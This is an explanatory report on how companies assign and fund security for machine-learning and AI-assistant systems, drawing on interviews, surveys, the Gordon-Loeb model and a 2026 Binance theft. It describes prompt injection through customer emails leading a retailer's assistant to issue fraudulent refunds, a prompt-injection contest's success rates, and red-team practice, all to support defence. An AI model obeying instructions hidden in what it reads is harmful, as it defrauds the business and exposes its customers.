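A security champion is cheaper than a specialist because the company does not have to hire anyone. Mink and colleagues recommend champions for machine-learning teams, citing studies of ordinary software in which champions improved awareness of security, communication with security staff and the adoption of defences. But they warn that a champion may lack the expertise or resources to build a defence against attacks on models, so they also recommend a specialist role. For companies that cannot afford a specialist, they suggest that a member of the security team learn more about machine learning. That person could at least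 handle simple measures, such as removing sensitive records from the training data.

Only one participant in Mink and colleagues' interviews reported having a dedicated team. More recently, *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposed eight roles for building and running machine-learning systems securely. One is a specialist engineer who monitors security, responds to incidents and tests the system. The other seven, from the business stakeholder to the data scientist, also need some knowledge of security.

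Knowledge is difficult to divide between roles even on paper. The framework lists training techniques for robust models under the data engineer and secure data handling under the data scientist, although the data scientist develops the model. The two entries may have been swapped by mistake. Zhang and colleagues apply the framework to a system that detects pedestrians and measure the trade-off between security and performance. This tests the defences but does not show whether a company that created the eight roles would install more defences.

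None of these studies compares the three arrangements in otherwise similar companies. The closest evidence is the app survey, in which developers with both an expert and a champion used the most security techniques. For the retailer, that would favour having someone in the AI team who takes an interest in security and can call a specialist elsewhere. But the survey is from 2019, concerns ordinary apps, and cannot show that the support caused the difference.

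### When testers are too close to developers

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), based on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, reports that testers who work closely with developers can become less inventive. They learn how the developers trained the model and then look for weaknesses that follow from the training method, so they tend to try the attacks that the developers have already prepared for.

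This finding relies mainly on one participant, a red-teaming researcher at a university. Nobody compared attacks by testers who were close to developers with attacks by testers who were not. Another participant said a manager told testers to use their imagination because engineers would already have fixed any attack published online. Testers who accept this may skip a known attack that still works. Ren and colleagues also recommend involving red teams throughout development, so they are not arguing for a complete separation of testers and developers.

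Two of the ordinary software teams studied by Assal and Chiasson offer some support. One required a security review by people outside the development team, because developers tend to assume that users would never do certain things. In the other, a newly hired tester tried to break the product and found serious problems that nobody had been looking for. The team then made security part of its regular testing. The tester may have been more skilled as well as new to the team.

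However, knowing how a defence works usually makes an attack stronger, as it did for the researchers who circumvented 13 published defences. Sharing the developers' assumptions probably limits a tester who works closely with them, whereas detailed knowledge of the system should help. The retailer could therefore give an outside tester the full design of its email filter, including the program that strips out white text, without having the tester work alongside its developers.

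## Who is assigned responsibility for securing a model

Staff who understand an attack and get on well with the security team can still leave a model undefended because nobody has told them to defend it. When Mink and colleagues asked their 21 participants who was responsible for security, one data scientist said nobody was. Another said that nobody cared about protecting models at the companies where they had worked.

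Other participants said security was someone else's responsibility. A machine-learning engineer with 14 years' experience said it was the security programmer's job. A data scientist who predicted property values thought web developers would be responsible for any bug, and a data analyst in government finance left security to the security or IT staff. A software engineer said the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. Participants named these roles regardless of whether the people in them knew anything about machine learning. A web developer could probably restrict who sends queries to the property-value model, but is unlikely to know how to retrain it.

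This gap can last a long time because an undefended model runs normally and scores well on accuracy, so nobody gets an error message or a complaint. The data scientists and the security team can each assume that the other has secured the model. Clients and managers seldom assign the task either. Several participants said that clients or managers set their project requirements and probably did not know about attacks on models.

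Two participants said they simply followed the company's rules or protocols. Asking people like them to build a defence could be an easy remedy, because they might well do it if they also had the time and knowledge. However, Mink and colleagues recruited freelancers, who may stick more closely than permanent staff to the work a client pays for.

A few people acted without being asked. The software engineer who would have held the owner responsible for a breach had also removed private information from a dataset, just because it seemed right. Another participant spoke of a code of honour. Such volunteers are useful, but they can only fix what they know about and can access, and their successors may not share their convictions.

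In a 2020 study by Kumar and colleagues, all 28 organisations interviewed said the security of AI systems was important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on models. These six were all large companies or government bodies, and they had not necessarily assigned anyone yet. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked futuristic. Some organisations expected their suppliers to deal with such attacks.

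Many companies still had no designated owner for AI risk in 2025. That year, Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, surveyed over 500 security professionals at two trade conferences, and 39% said their organisation had no such owner (CIO Influence, *Shadow AI Pervasive, Including in Cybersecurity Teams, Mindgard Survey Warns*). In another survey, 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team, and in most of the others the ordinary IT or security staff were responsible for AI security (BetaNews, *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*, 2025).

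### Why surveys disagree about the owner

Survey estimates of how often the security team owns AI security range from 14.5% to 96%, even though the two extremes come from surveys conducted within a few months of each other.

In Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a survey that Google paid for, the security team led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations. This is in the middle of the surveys' figures. The lowest is from Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025). Sutherland (2025), in *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks*, attributes the same results to Acuvity, an AI security vendor. The highest is from Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), which uses answers from July and August 2025, according to Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026).

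| Survey | Who answered | Responsibility for what | Share naming the CISO or security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals | Protecting AI systems | 53% |
| Acuvity, in Proofpoint | About 275 senior US staff in security, IT, risk and compliance | "AI security", one answer only | 14.5% |
| Mindgard, in CIO Influence | Over 500 security professionals | Managing AI risk | 38% |
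| Splunk | 650 CISOs | AI governance and risk management | 96% |

Much of the spread probably comes from who answered. Splunk's respondents were all CISOs describing their own job, and a CISO can share responsibility for AI governance with several other people. Acuvity's respondents included chief information officers (CIOs), who run a company's IT, and chief data officers, and they may well have named their own departments. The CIO or IT organisation came first in Acuvity's survey with 29% and the chief data officer second with 17.4%, but the published results are not broken down by job, so readers can't check whether respondents favoured their own departments.

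In another survey, answers varied with seniority. Heimdal, a security vendor, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals. According to its announcement on TechRound, 29% of senior US executives thought their organisation had AI risk under control, but only 7% of the mid-level staff who managed that risk agreed. In the UK the figures were 18% and 11%. Executives and practitioners could easily differ on who owns model security too, though this question was about risk.

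The answer options also affect the results. Acuvity offered "CIO/IT Org" and "CISO/Security Org" as separate options, although in some companies the security team is part of IT. Another option, infrastructure and operations teams, received 15%. Together the three options account for 58.5%, close to the Cloud Security Alliance's 53%. Some companies also have no CISO to name. In a survey of 662 technology leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the consultancy Deloitte found that only 49% had one in 2026, up from 31% in 2023.

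Acuvity's published answers include "shared responsibility", chosen by 10.1% of respondents, but not "nobody". Respondents at companies where nobody was responsible may have chosen whoever seemed closest, perhaps the CIO who bought the software. Mindgard's respondents could say that nobody was responsible, and many did. If they chose no other answer, about six in ten of the rest named the security team.

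Acuvity's respondents may also have been thinking of employees who use chatbots without permission, the subject of much of the report. A CIO might reasonably treat that as a question of which software the company approves.

The CISO's fourth place in the Acuvity ranking means little, because only one or two respondents separate the CISO from the infrastructure team in third, and the gap to the chief data officer is within sampling error. The CIO's lead over the CISO, however, is too large to be chance. According to the report's summary, 39% of organisations lack any form of AI governance, but only 3% of respondents chose "none". The 39% includes 20% who described their governance as "defined".

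The surveys are compatible if security teams are often expected to protect AI systems that formally belong to someone else. The Cloud Security Alliance's results, as described in Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*, also suggest this. Dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups all helped decide how to deploy AI, and CISOs often shared oversight of the budget for securing it with technology and business leaders.

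### Four kinds of responsibility

Being responsible for a model's security can mean doing the work, having the power to block a release, controlling the budget, or taking the blame after an incident. The software engineer in Mink and colleagues' study did some of the work and expected the owner to take the blame. None of the four ownership questions in the table separates these meanings, so a CISO who can stop a launch and one who can only advise against it would both count as responsible.

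Many CISOs do not control their company's AI security budget. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 113 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search in April and May 2026. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 81% controlled the AI security budget, compared with 50% of pessimists.

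The amounts may also be small. HiddenLayer, another vendor of AI security tools, found that 91% of organisations had added a budget for AI security for 2025, but more than 40% had allocated less than a tenth of their budget to it. The consultancy BCG reports that total cyber security spending grew by 12% in 2025, against an expected 7%, and attributes much of the continuing growth to AI. A larger security budget may not pay for changes to a model, because the engineers who would make them usually work for another department.

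The blame placed on CISOs seems to be growing faster than their authority. In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs worried about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier*. The article adds that this is changing how they document risks and talk to the board. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) describes companies that deployed AI first and left security teams "responsible for decisions they didn't make".

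### The retailer's refund check

Suppose the online retailer is about to let its assistant issue refunds. An AI engineer knows that a customer's email could contain hidden instructions, and wants to add code that checks the order system for a manager's approval before any large refund. The work would take the engineer two weeks. At this retailer, the product manager decides when the assistant launches, the CIO controls the budget, and the CISO would have to explain any fraud to the board.

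The engineer suggests the check to the product manager, who writes the team's task list. The product manager has targets for answering customers faster, and so puts the check at the bottom of the list. The CISO hears about the check and asks for it to be done before launch, but cannot give the engineer orders or stop the release.

The CISO then asks the CIO to pay for a contractor. The CIO replies that the assistant belongs to customer service, which should pay, but customer service has no budget for security. The CISO writes a memo recording the risk, everyone acknowledges it, and the assistant goes live without the check, although nobody has refused to build it. A month later, a fraudster collects several thousand pounds in refunds from the retailer, and the memo protects only the CISO.

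Now suppose the product manager has all four kinds of responsibility. He or she directs the engineer, sets the launch date, pays for the two weeks and will have to account for any fraudulent refunds. The decision takes one conversation, and the person who gains from an early launch also answers for any losses it causes.

This arrangement also has weaknesses. A product manager who has never heard of prompt injection will not use these powers to prevent it, and nobody else can object if the check is poor. The fraud may also come to light only after the product manager has collected a launch bonus and changed jobs.

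The retailer could instead give full responsibility to the CISO, who understands the threat and has no reason to rush the launch. But the CISO gets no credit for quick replies to customers, and might insist that staff approve every refund. The CISO would also need engineers who can work on the assistant, which means hiring them or taking them from the AI team. The rest of the AI team might then stop thinking about security. Mink and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which developers who relied on designated experts came to see security as someone else's responsibility.

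The product manager seems the better choice, if someone else can stop the release. The original arrangement is probably the worst, because the person who would take the blame could do little except write memos.

### Whether committees and named owners raise adoption

According to IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee, and more than 85% of CISOs have introduced or updated an AI policy. Security leaders were split roughly in half over whether they needed formal governance structures or policy updates were enough. Part of the difficulty is that AI governance also covers bias, regulation and transparency, which go beyond a CISO's usual work.

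A committee could help the retailer by deciding who pays for the check. But it might spend most of its time on which chatbots employees may use, a subject that takes up much of the IANS article. It could also adopt a policy and never ask whether anyone has carried it out.

Policies are more common than defences. In the 2026 survey of 113 CISOs, IANS found that 66% of organisations had a separate AI policy, but only 19% had detection and defences for prompt injection. At least about seven in ten of those with a policy therefore lacked these defences. Of all the organisations surveyed, 31% logged and monitored prompts, and 15% filtered the model's output or limited its responses.

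These are among the few figures that directly measure defences for language models, though CISOs may not know about a filter that an engineer or a supplier added. BCG's March 2026 survey of 302 CISOs found a similar but smaller gap between the 41% that had formal AI governance policies and the 23% that monitored or logged their agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance is more positive about governance, which it calls the strongest predictor of readiness for AI. Among organisations with comprehensive policies, 46% reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies. Organisations with comprehensive policies were also the most likely to have tried AI in their security work, at 70%, compared with 43% and 39% for the other two groups.

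These figures measure how much organisations use AI, not how well they protect it. An organisation with good policies and many agents has more to defend than one with neither, and may be no safer. Large or wealthy companies can also afford both policies and agents, and that alone would produce the same pattern even if the policies had no effect.

The evidence on named owners has a similar limitation. In the survey that Lagonsin describes, 74% of optimistic CISOs said their company had clearly defined who owned AI governance, compared with 40% of pessimists. But optimists were also more likely to have a fully staffed security team (41% against 9%) and leaders with a fair or good understanding of AI risk (80% against 48%). Any of these differences could explain their optimism, and pessimistic CISOs may be more inclined to call ownership unclear.

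CISOs' ratings of their current AI risk varied with the maturity of their security programmes, averaging 3.7 out of 10 for mature programmes and 7.8 for immature ones. Optimism about the next two years also had little to do with these ratings. Clear ownership may give CISOs a reason to expect improvement, but it does not show that a defence is already running.

None of these surveys compares the defences of otherwise similar companies with and without a committee or a named owner. Naming an owner plausibly helps, because participants in Mink and colleagues' study did the tasks they were given and neglected the others. Mink and colleagues recommend explicit assignment for this reason, citing software research in which tasks assigned by managers took priority over security as time passed. But an owner who has no time, money or authority over the engineers may not improve the company's defences,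 even though the company can then report in a survey that it has one.

Some of the measures of AI governance that Deloitte suggests would reveal this problem better than others. The retailer could raise the percentage of AI agents with an assigned owner to 100% just by filling in a spreadsheet. Measuring the time it takes to revoke an agent's access would reveal more, because someone would have to try shutting off the assistant's refund tool and might find that the named owner has no permission to do it.

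### The case for shared ownership

Deloitte argues that no single department can manage AI risk because it involves security, operations, data, legal compliance and suppliers. The refund check supports this because it needs people from several departments. Mink and colleagues also favour a collective effort, partly because developers might leave everything to a designated expert.

Sharing responsibility can easily lead back to everyone assuming that someone else is doing the work. In HiddenLayer's survey, 73% of respondents reported internal conflict over who owned AI security controls. Several teams may have wanted control, or each may have wanted another team to take it. The first possibility is less worrying, because at least someone is trying to do the job.

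Deloitte proposes sharing the work but making one person accountable for the outcome. Each important use of AI would have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk. The company would write down in advance who can approve a launch, who can pause the system, and which actions need human approval. The CISO would help set the controls but would not automatically own the business outcome.

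At the retailer, the product manager would be accountable for fraudulent refunds and would fund the check from the assistant's budget. The AI engineer would be assigned the check and given two weeks for it. The CISO could switch off the refund tool without asking the product manager, who could appeal to the chief executive afterwards.

Deloitte's proposal is a professional judgement that nobody seems to have tested, and Deloitte sells advice on this kind of reorganisation. The arrangement also depends on people using their powers. A CISO who switches off refunds during a busy week and is wrong about the threat may hesitate the next time.

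## How companies weigh the risk of attack against the cost of a defence

Whoever is responsible for a model's security still has to decide whether a defence is worth its cost. At the retailer, the product manager would need to know how likely an attack on the assistant is, how much it would cost the company, and how much of that loss the defence would prevent. Companies seldom have good figures for any of these, and their own past incidents may influence them more than any calculation.

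### Which companies take more measures

Grosse and colleagues tested four possible predictors of how many security measures, out of seven, their 139 respondents' organisations had taken for AI. They entered the predictors together in an ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps.

| Predictor | p-value |
|---|---|
| How many times someone had circumvented the organisation's AI systems | 0.012 |
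| The respondent's estimate of the risk of an attack in the next 12 months | 0.013 |
| How far the AI projects had got, from evaluating uses to over five years in production | 0.004 |
| Number of employees | 0.87 |

The first three were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and company size was far from significant. The effects were modest. Based on the coefficients, someone who rated the risk very high would report roughly one or two more measures than someone who rated it very low.

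The researchers thought company size might matter because larger companies have more staff to spare. But the questionnaire's top category, chosen by about a third of respondents, was more than 500 employees, so a firm of 600 people and a multinational were grouped together.

Companies may well be responding to the danger they perceive, but the results have other possible explanations. The seven measures include documentation and incident response, and a company that has just had a break-in will probably write an incident plan whether or not it changes its models. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a company that monitors its systems will notice attacks that another company misses. Few of the incidents respondents described were attacks on machine learning, so the results may not hold for such attacks.

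Respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning reported an average of 3.45 measures, compared with 2.72 for the others. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.0024 for this difference, but its appendix gives 0.05, so the evidence is either strong or borderline, depending on which figure is correct.

About half the respondents rated the risk of an attack in the next year as low or very low, and only 17% rated it high or very high. Some had good reasons to see little risk. Seven dismissed model stealing because outsiders could not query their models, and three because they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon lose its value. Others dismissed evasion because they believed attackers could not reach the data their models read. That may be true of a factory's sensors, but not of a retailer's model that reads incoming email, since anyone can send one.

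### No tests, no alarms, no budget

A company that believes the risk of attack is low may not look for attacks, and because it finds none, it can go on believing the risk is low. All the parts of this loop appear in the interviews that Mink and colleagues conducted before 2023, though they do not describe it as a loop.

Before release, the participants checked how well their models performed on ordinary data. A model can score well on such a test whether it is easy or hard to attack. Some also tried to break their models by hand. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that the model got wrong, and others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. These tests might reveal a weakness by luck, but nobody designed them with an attacker in mind.

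After release, one engineer's team compared the current data with the previous month's, which might reveal a clumsy poisoning attack. A speech-recognition researcher waited for clients to report errors. Several participants did not monitor their models at all. Neither comparing data nor waiting for reports would be likely to catch evasion, because a fraudster who gets one refund claim past a model barely changes its average accuracy.

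Without a failed test or a recorded attack, a data scientist has no evidence to give a manager who asks why the company should pay for a defence. The manager therefore assigns no money, so nobody tests or monitors the model for attacks, and the evidence is never collected. The defence contractor in the study avoided this loop because its field attracts frequent attacks, but its team still had to persuade its data providers that the attacks were real.

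A period without known attacks can be very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose attackers have a 25% chance each year of succeeding against the retailer's assistant. If the retailer would notice every success, the chance of it noticing none in three years is 42%, so noticing none would be mildly reassuring. If it would notice only one success in ten, that chance is 93%, and the retailer would learn almost nothing from noticing none.

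Monitoring was still far from universal in IANS's 2026 survey of CISOs. A log only helps if someone knows what to look for. At the retailer, a weekly list of refunds with no matching approval in the order system would be more useful than a complete but unread record of the assistant's conversations.

Mink and colleagues recommend that companies first set up ways to monitor these risks and prepare to respond, without prescribing particular defences. One of their reasons is that a defence bought today may not work against future attacks. This seems sensible for a company that doesn't know whether anyone is attacking it, though monitoring alone would not prevent a first successful attack, such as a fraudulent refund.

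### Threats that a small company had missed

Threat modelling can start before any attack has happened. Developers draw a diagram of a system's parts and the data that flows between them, then look for ways to attack each part. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI to a system at a small German company. The system uses language models to read customers' emails and attachments and write market reports, so it has much in common with the retailer's assistant.

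Seven members of the company's development team then read the results and rated each method. They consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. The team was working in 2026 with a system that read emails from strangers, yet one member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have discovered on its own that data could leak through cloud services.

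The methods also missed many of the risks on a list of ten common ones for language-model applications, published by the security organisation OWASP. Nine of the ten applied to this system, and even the best methods covered only four. None identified excessive agency, in which a model has the power to do more than it should. An assistant that can issue refunds without approval is one example, so the retailer could use any of these methods and still overlook its most expensive problem.

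Developers gave the best ratings, including for effort, to the one method that came with a software tool. They said regular use would require templates, a short training session, a connection to their existing task list and clear ownership. But they had read a report by the researchers and had not applied the methods, so their ratings of effort were partly guesses. Three of the paper's five authors work for a German company, apparently the one in the study.

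Threat modelling gives the retailer a list of things that could go wrong but not their probabilities, so a manager with a limited budget may put the whole list aside.

### Experts and lost accuracy

The costs of a defence are usually easier to see. The defence contractor interviewed by Mink and colleagues estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, who with their resources would cost millions of dollars a year. This was one person's estimate, from an industry with determined attackers, and a company that only wants to limit refunds needs much less. Still, few small companies could afford even one such specialist, and participants also complained that they had no time for the work.

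Some defences also make the model less accurate. A data analyst in government finance said that the bank would not accept this because it did not want to lose money, and that the security staff, not the people building the models, would have to adapt. An engineer in logistics thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could otherwise make the whole project collapse. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ mainly over how likely and how serious the attack is.

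Even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive. If the retailer's fraud model scores 200,000 claims a year and adversarial training lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, it will make 2,000 more mistakes. At an average of $40 each, those mistakes cost $80,000 a year, whether or not anyone attacks. The data scientist can see the drop in accuracy on a chart on the day of the change, but nobody has a record of the attacks that the training prevented.

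For the assistant, the equivalent drawback is that a filter blocks some honest customers' emails. Product managers are likely to hear about this quickly, because those customers complain.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Economists have a standard way to compare the cost of security with an uncertain loss. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, published in 2002, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let L be the loss from a breach, v the probability of a breach with no further security, and z the amount spent. Spending lowers the probability from v to S(z, v), so the company's expected net benefit is

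[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

A company's net benefit from security spending is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. The first dollars usually buy the most protection. The best amount to spend, z*, is therefore reached when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss, because each dollar after that prevents less than a dollar of loss.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad classes of functions describing how security spending reduces the probability of a breach, the best amount for a company to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it expects without further security (*Investing in Cybersecurity*). The best amount is often much lower.

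A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose spending z reduces the probability of a loss L exponentially, from v to S = v × exp(−az), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. If spending is worthwhile at all, the best amount is z* = ln(avL)/a. As a share of the expected loss vL, this is ln(x)/x, where x = avL, which is at most 1/e, or about 37%.

A company needs to spend only a little when protection is very cheap (large x), and most of its spending would be wasted when protection is very expensive (small x). The share is highest in between, at x = e, where the spending cuts the probability of a breach by 63%. For the same reason, Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company should not necessarily spend most on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may cost too much.

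Mathematicians have since extended the ceiling to many more functions, but it still has exceptions. Some defences achieve nothing until the company has paid for them in full. If spending $90,000 would completely remove a risk with an expected loss of $100,000, and spending any less would achieve nothing, the company should spend the $90,000. The best amount can also be well above 37% of the expected loss in models where the attacker reacts to the defence. Both exceptions are relevant to email filters, because a partly built filter is useless and attackers adapt to working ones.

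### When a $350,000 defence pays

Suppose the retailer can protect its assistant with an email filter, staff to review the alerts and a yearly red-team test, which together cost $350,000 a year. It fears an attack in which someone uses the assistant to issue fraudulent refunds and copy customer records, at a total cost of $3 million. These measures would cut the probability of such an attack by 60%.

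If p is the yearly probability of such an attack succeeding without the package, the package prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × p × $3 million, or $1.8 million × p. This exceeds the package's yearly cost of $350,000 only if p is above about 19%. If p is 10%, the retailer would lose $170,000 a year on average by buying the package. If p is 30%, it would gain $190,000.

At the break-even point, the package costs 60% of the expected loss, well above the Gordon-Loeb ceiling. It falls below the ceiling only when p reaches about 32%. Between 19% and 32%, buying the package is better than buying nothing, but a smaller package would be better if the retailer can buy protection in small amounts with diminishing returns.

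The engineer's check for a manager's approval would take two weeks to build and could probably prevent some of these attacks. If it costs $10,000 and prevents 30% of them, it is worth its cost if the probability of an attack is above about 1%. The package would then have fewer attacks left to prevent, so its break-even probability would rise from 19% to about 28% if the two defences work independently. The retailer should therefore build the check first and then decide about the package.

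The 60% is also uncertain. Attackers who know about a filter can often evade it, and if the package prevented only 30% of attacks, the break-even point would be 39%. Lost sales matter less in this example. If the filter blocked honest customers and cost the company $100,000 in profit a year, the break-even point would be 25%.

The expected-loss calculation treats a certain cost of $350,000 as equivalent to an uncertain loss that averages $350,000. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $3 million might reasonably pay more than $350,000 to avoid that risk, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected claims. A large retailer has less reason to pay extra because it could absorb the loss.

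### When customers bear part of the loss

Farrow (2016) points out in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that L in the model is the company's own loss. But if an attacker copies the retailer's customer records, some of the harm falls on customers, who may lose money to identity fraud or spend days dealing with their banks. These losses don't appear in the retailer's accounts unless it compensates them. With the total loss still at $3 million, the retailer's break-even point depends on how much of that loss customers bear.

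| Borne by customers | Borne by the retailer | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 million | 19% |
| $1 million | $2 million | 29% |
| $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 39% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 58% |

Suppose the probability is 25% and customers bear $1 million. The package would prevent an expected loss of $450,000 a year for $350,000, so the retailer and its customers together would be better off with it. But the retailer's share of the saving is only $300,000, so it would lose $50,000 a year by buying the package. A manager who turned it down would have calculated correctly, and better information about attacks would not change the decision.

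Making the retailer pay full compensation would bring its break-even point back to 19%. Customers who leave after a data breach have a similar effect, because their lost business adds to the retailer's own loss. This effect is stronger when customers hear about the breach and can shop elsewhere.

### The case for leaving out a defence

These calculations must use the probability of attacks that the defence would stop. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that companies can reasonably give low priority to many of the attacks that researchers study. Gradients show which small change to an input would alter a model's output most. Attackers who want money will choose the cheapest method that works, which seldom involves computing gradients.

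The evidence includes a study of 100 phishing pages, which the US taxonomy of attacks also cites. The attackers used methods that require no knowledge of machine learning. They cropped and blurred images, altered the style of the impersonated company's name on 25 pages, and left the name out on 16.

But the researchers examined only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so they would have missed any attack that led the detector to classify a page as harmless. They also acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients.

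Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar economic argument in 2022. He said the expensive part of such an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no recognisable pattern, rather than calculating the change to an input. Plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors, so he asked why anyone should deal with this one first.

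People's time can be a large part of an attacker's costs. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, four teams got all ten test pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two specialists, used only 320 queries but took 42 days. Another competitor, working alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. A company should not assume that limiting queries makes attacks expensive, since a patient expert may need very few.

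Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a model is usually only one part of a system. Facebook's defence against spam checks whether a program is posting, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves normally, before a model judges the content. A company with such layers loses less when an attacker fools the content model. Researchers often ignore these other layers, as well as the cost of a defence. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that 27% did not mention costs.

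For the retailer's fraud model, this is a good argument against adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist tiny, carefully calculated changes. A fraudster can split a claim in two without calculating anything, and adversarial training may not help with that. The retailer still has reason to check for several claims from the same address, since that could reveal a split claim.

Apruzzese and colleagues' argument also needs updating for language models. They wrote in December 2022, when attacking a model directly usually took expertise or patience, but prompt injection takes little of either. If criminals choose the easiest method, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and pays out money should be an attractive target, so the same reasoning now supports defending it.

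### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Publicly reported incidents still mostly involve older methods. Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers* describes a scam in which a friend of a software developer reportedly lost $2 million after a call with an imitated voice, and a software package, probably written by an AI, that contained hidden malware. In both cases the criminals used AI to attack people or their computers rather than attacking a model.

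The same article describes a contest in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against AI agents. More than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded, and even the best model failed 1.5% of the time. But the organisers offered $170,000 in prizes, so the contest doesn't show how often criminals try such attacks on a retailer.

The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of the company's own AI tools. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.

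In September the attackers posed as company executives who were recruiting and persuaded another employee to download a coding assignment containing malware. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy new software on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious script that launched the theft.

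Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The other steps were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says of these steps that "None of it required a model". Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but the published sequence of events supports his account.

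The theft therefore largely fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view of attackers. Adversarial training or differential privacy would not have prevented it. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the attackers hid instructions in something the AI tool read or simply typed requests from the stolen account. An injection filter could have helped only in the first case, while stricter limits on what the tool could access might have helped in both.

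However, the theft also shows the danger of estimating risk from past incidents. Segal called it the first large incident on the public record in which attackers used the victim's own AI tools. In September 2026, a company estimating the probability of such an attack from earlier cases would have put it at zero.

When the potential loss is this large, even a tiny probability of attack can justify a defence. Binance said it would absorb the loss rather than pass it on to customers, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). A defence that cost $350,000 a year and cut the probability of a $6.3 billion loss by 60% would pay for itself if the annual probability of that loss were otherwise above about one in 11,000. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. If it recovered all of that, the threshold would rise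 only to about one in 6,000.

A theft from a cryptocurrency exchange is weak evidence about whether the retailer's own probability of attack is above or below the break-even point of 19%. Surveys are not much better. In Anjuna's survey, 20% of respondents knew of a security incident involving AI, but such an incident could be an employee pasting a document into a chatbot, and few would cost $3 million.

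The retailer's own records would be the best evidence, but employees may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that someone who ran malware during a job interview can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such employees. The same could apply to an engineer who gave the assistant too much access and later noticed odd refunds.

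## Project deadlines and the timing of security tests

A deadline can keep a defence out of a product even when managers would have paid for it. The schedule may leave the team no time to learn about attacks or build a defence. If the team looks for weaknesses only in the last weeks, it may find one that it cannot fix before the launch date.

### Time that nobody sets aside

Several practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed worked under time pressure. An engineer in logistics said that project schedules were so short that they left "no time nor energy" for defences. A software engineer who worked with survey data had no time to read all the research papers that a specialist would, and said that even learning about the attacks would require setting time aside.

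Participants generally learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required. The compliance courses covered passwords and phishing, and projects rarely involved attacks on models. Anyone who wanted more than a podcast or a blog post therefore had to read research papers. One data scientist needed to read a paper three or four times to understand it, and an engineer said that reproducing a paper's results was never straightforward.

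Many participants would have looked for a ready-made defence in the software libraries or cloud services they already used, but none knew of one. An engineer might add a defence from a familiar library in an afternoon, while building the same defence from a paper could take weeks. Better tools would therefore relieve some of the time pressure even if deadlines stayed the same.

More time would not help everyone. The logistics engineer, who left security to the security programmer, might have spent a spare week on something else. Clients who pay freelancers by the project also have little reason to pay for a week of reading, although permanent staff may have more time for it.

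Newer studies do not seem to have measured how deadlines affect the security of language-model products. The closest evidence is about software developers who use AI agents in their own work. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry*. At seven companies, AI only assisted developers, for example by generating or explaining code. Four gave agents limited tasks such as code review, and one ran several agents together.

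All four companies that gave agents limited tasks had a person check the results, and one company in a safety-regulated field required two people for each code review. Participants feared losing track of their own code because the AI produced it faster than they could read it. Two said that for complex or unusual tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check what the AI had written.

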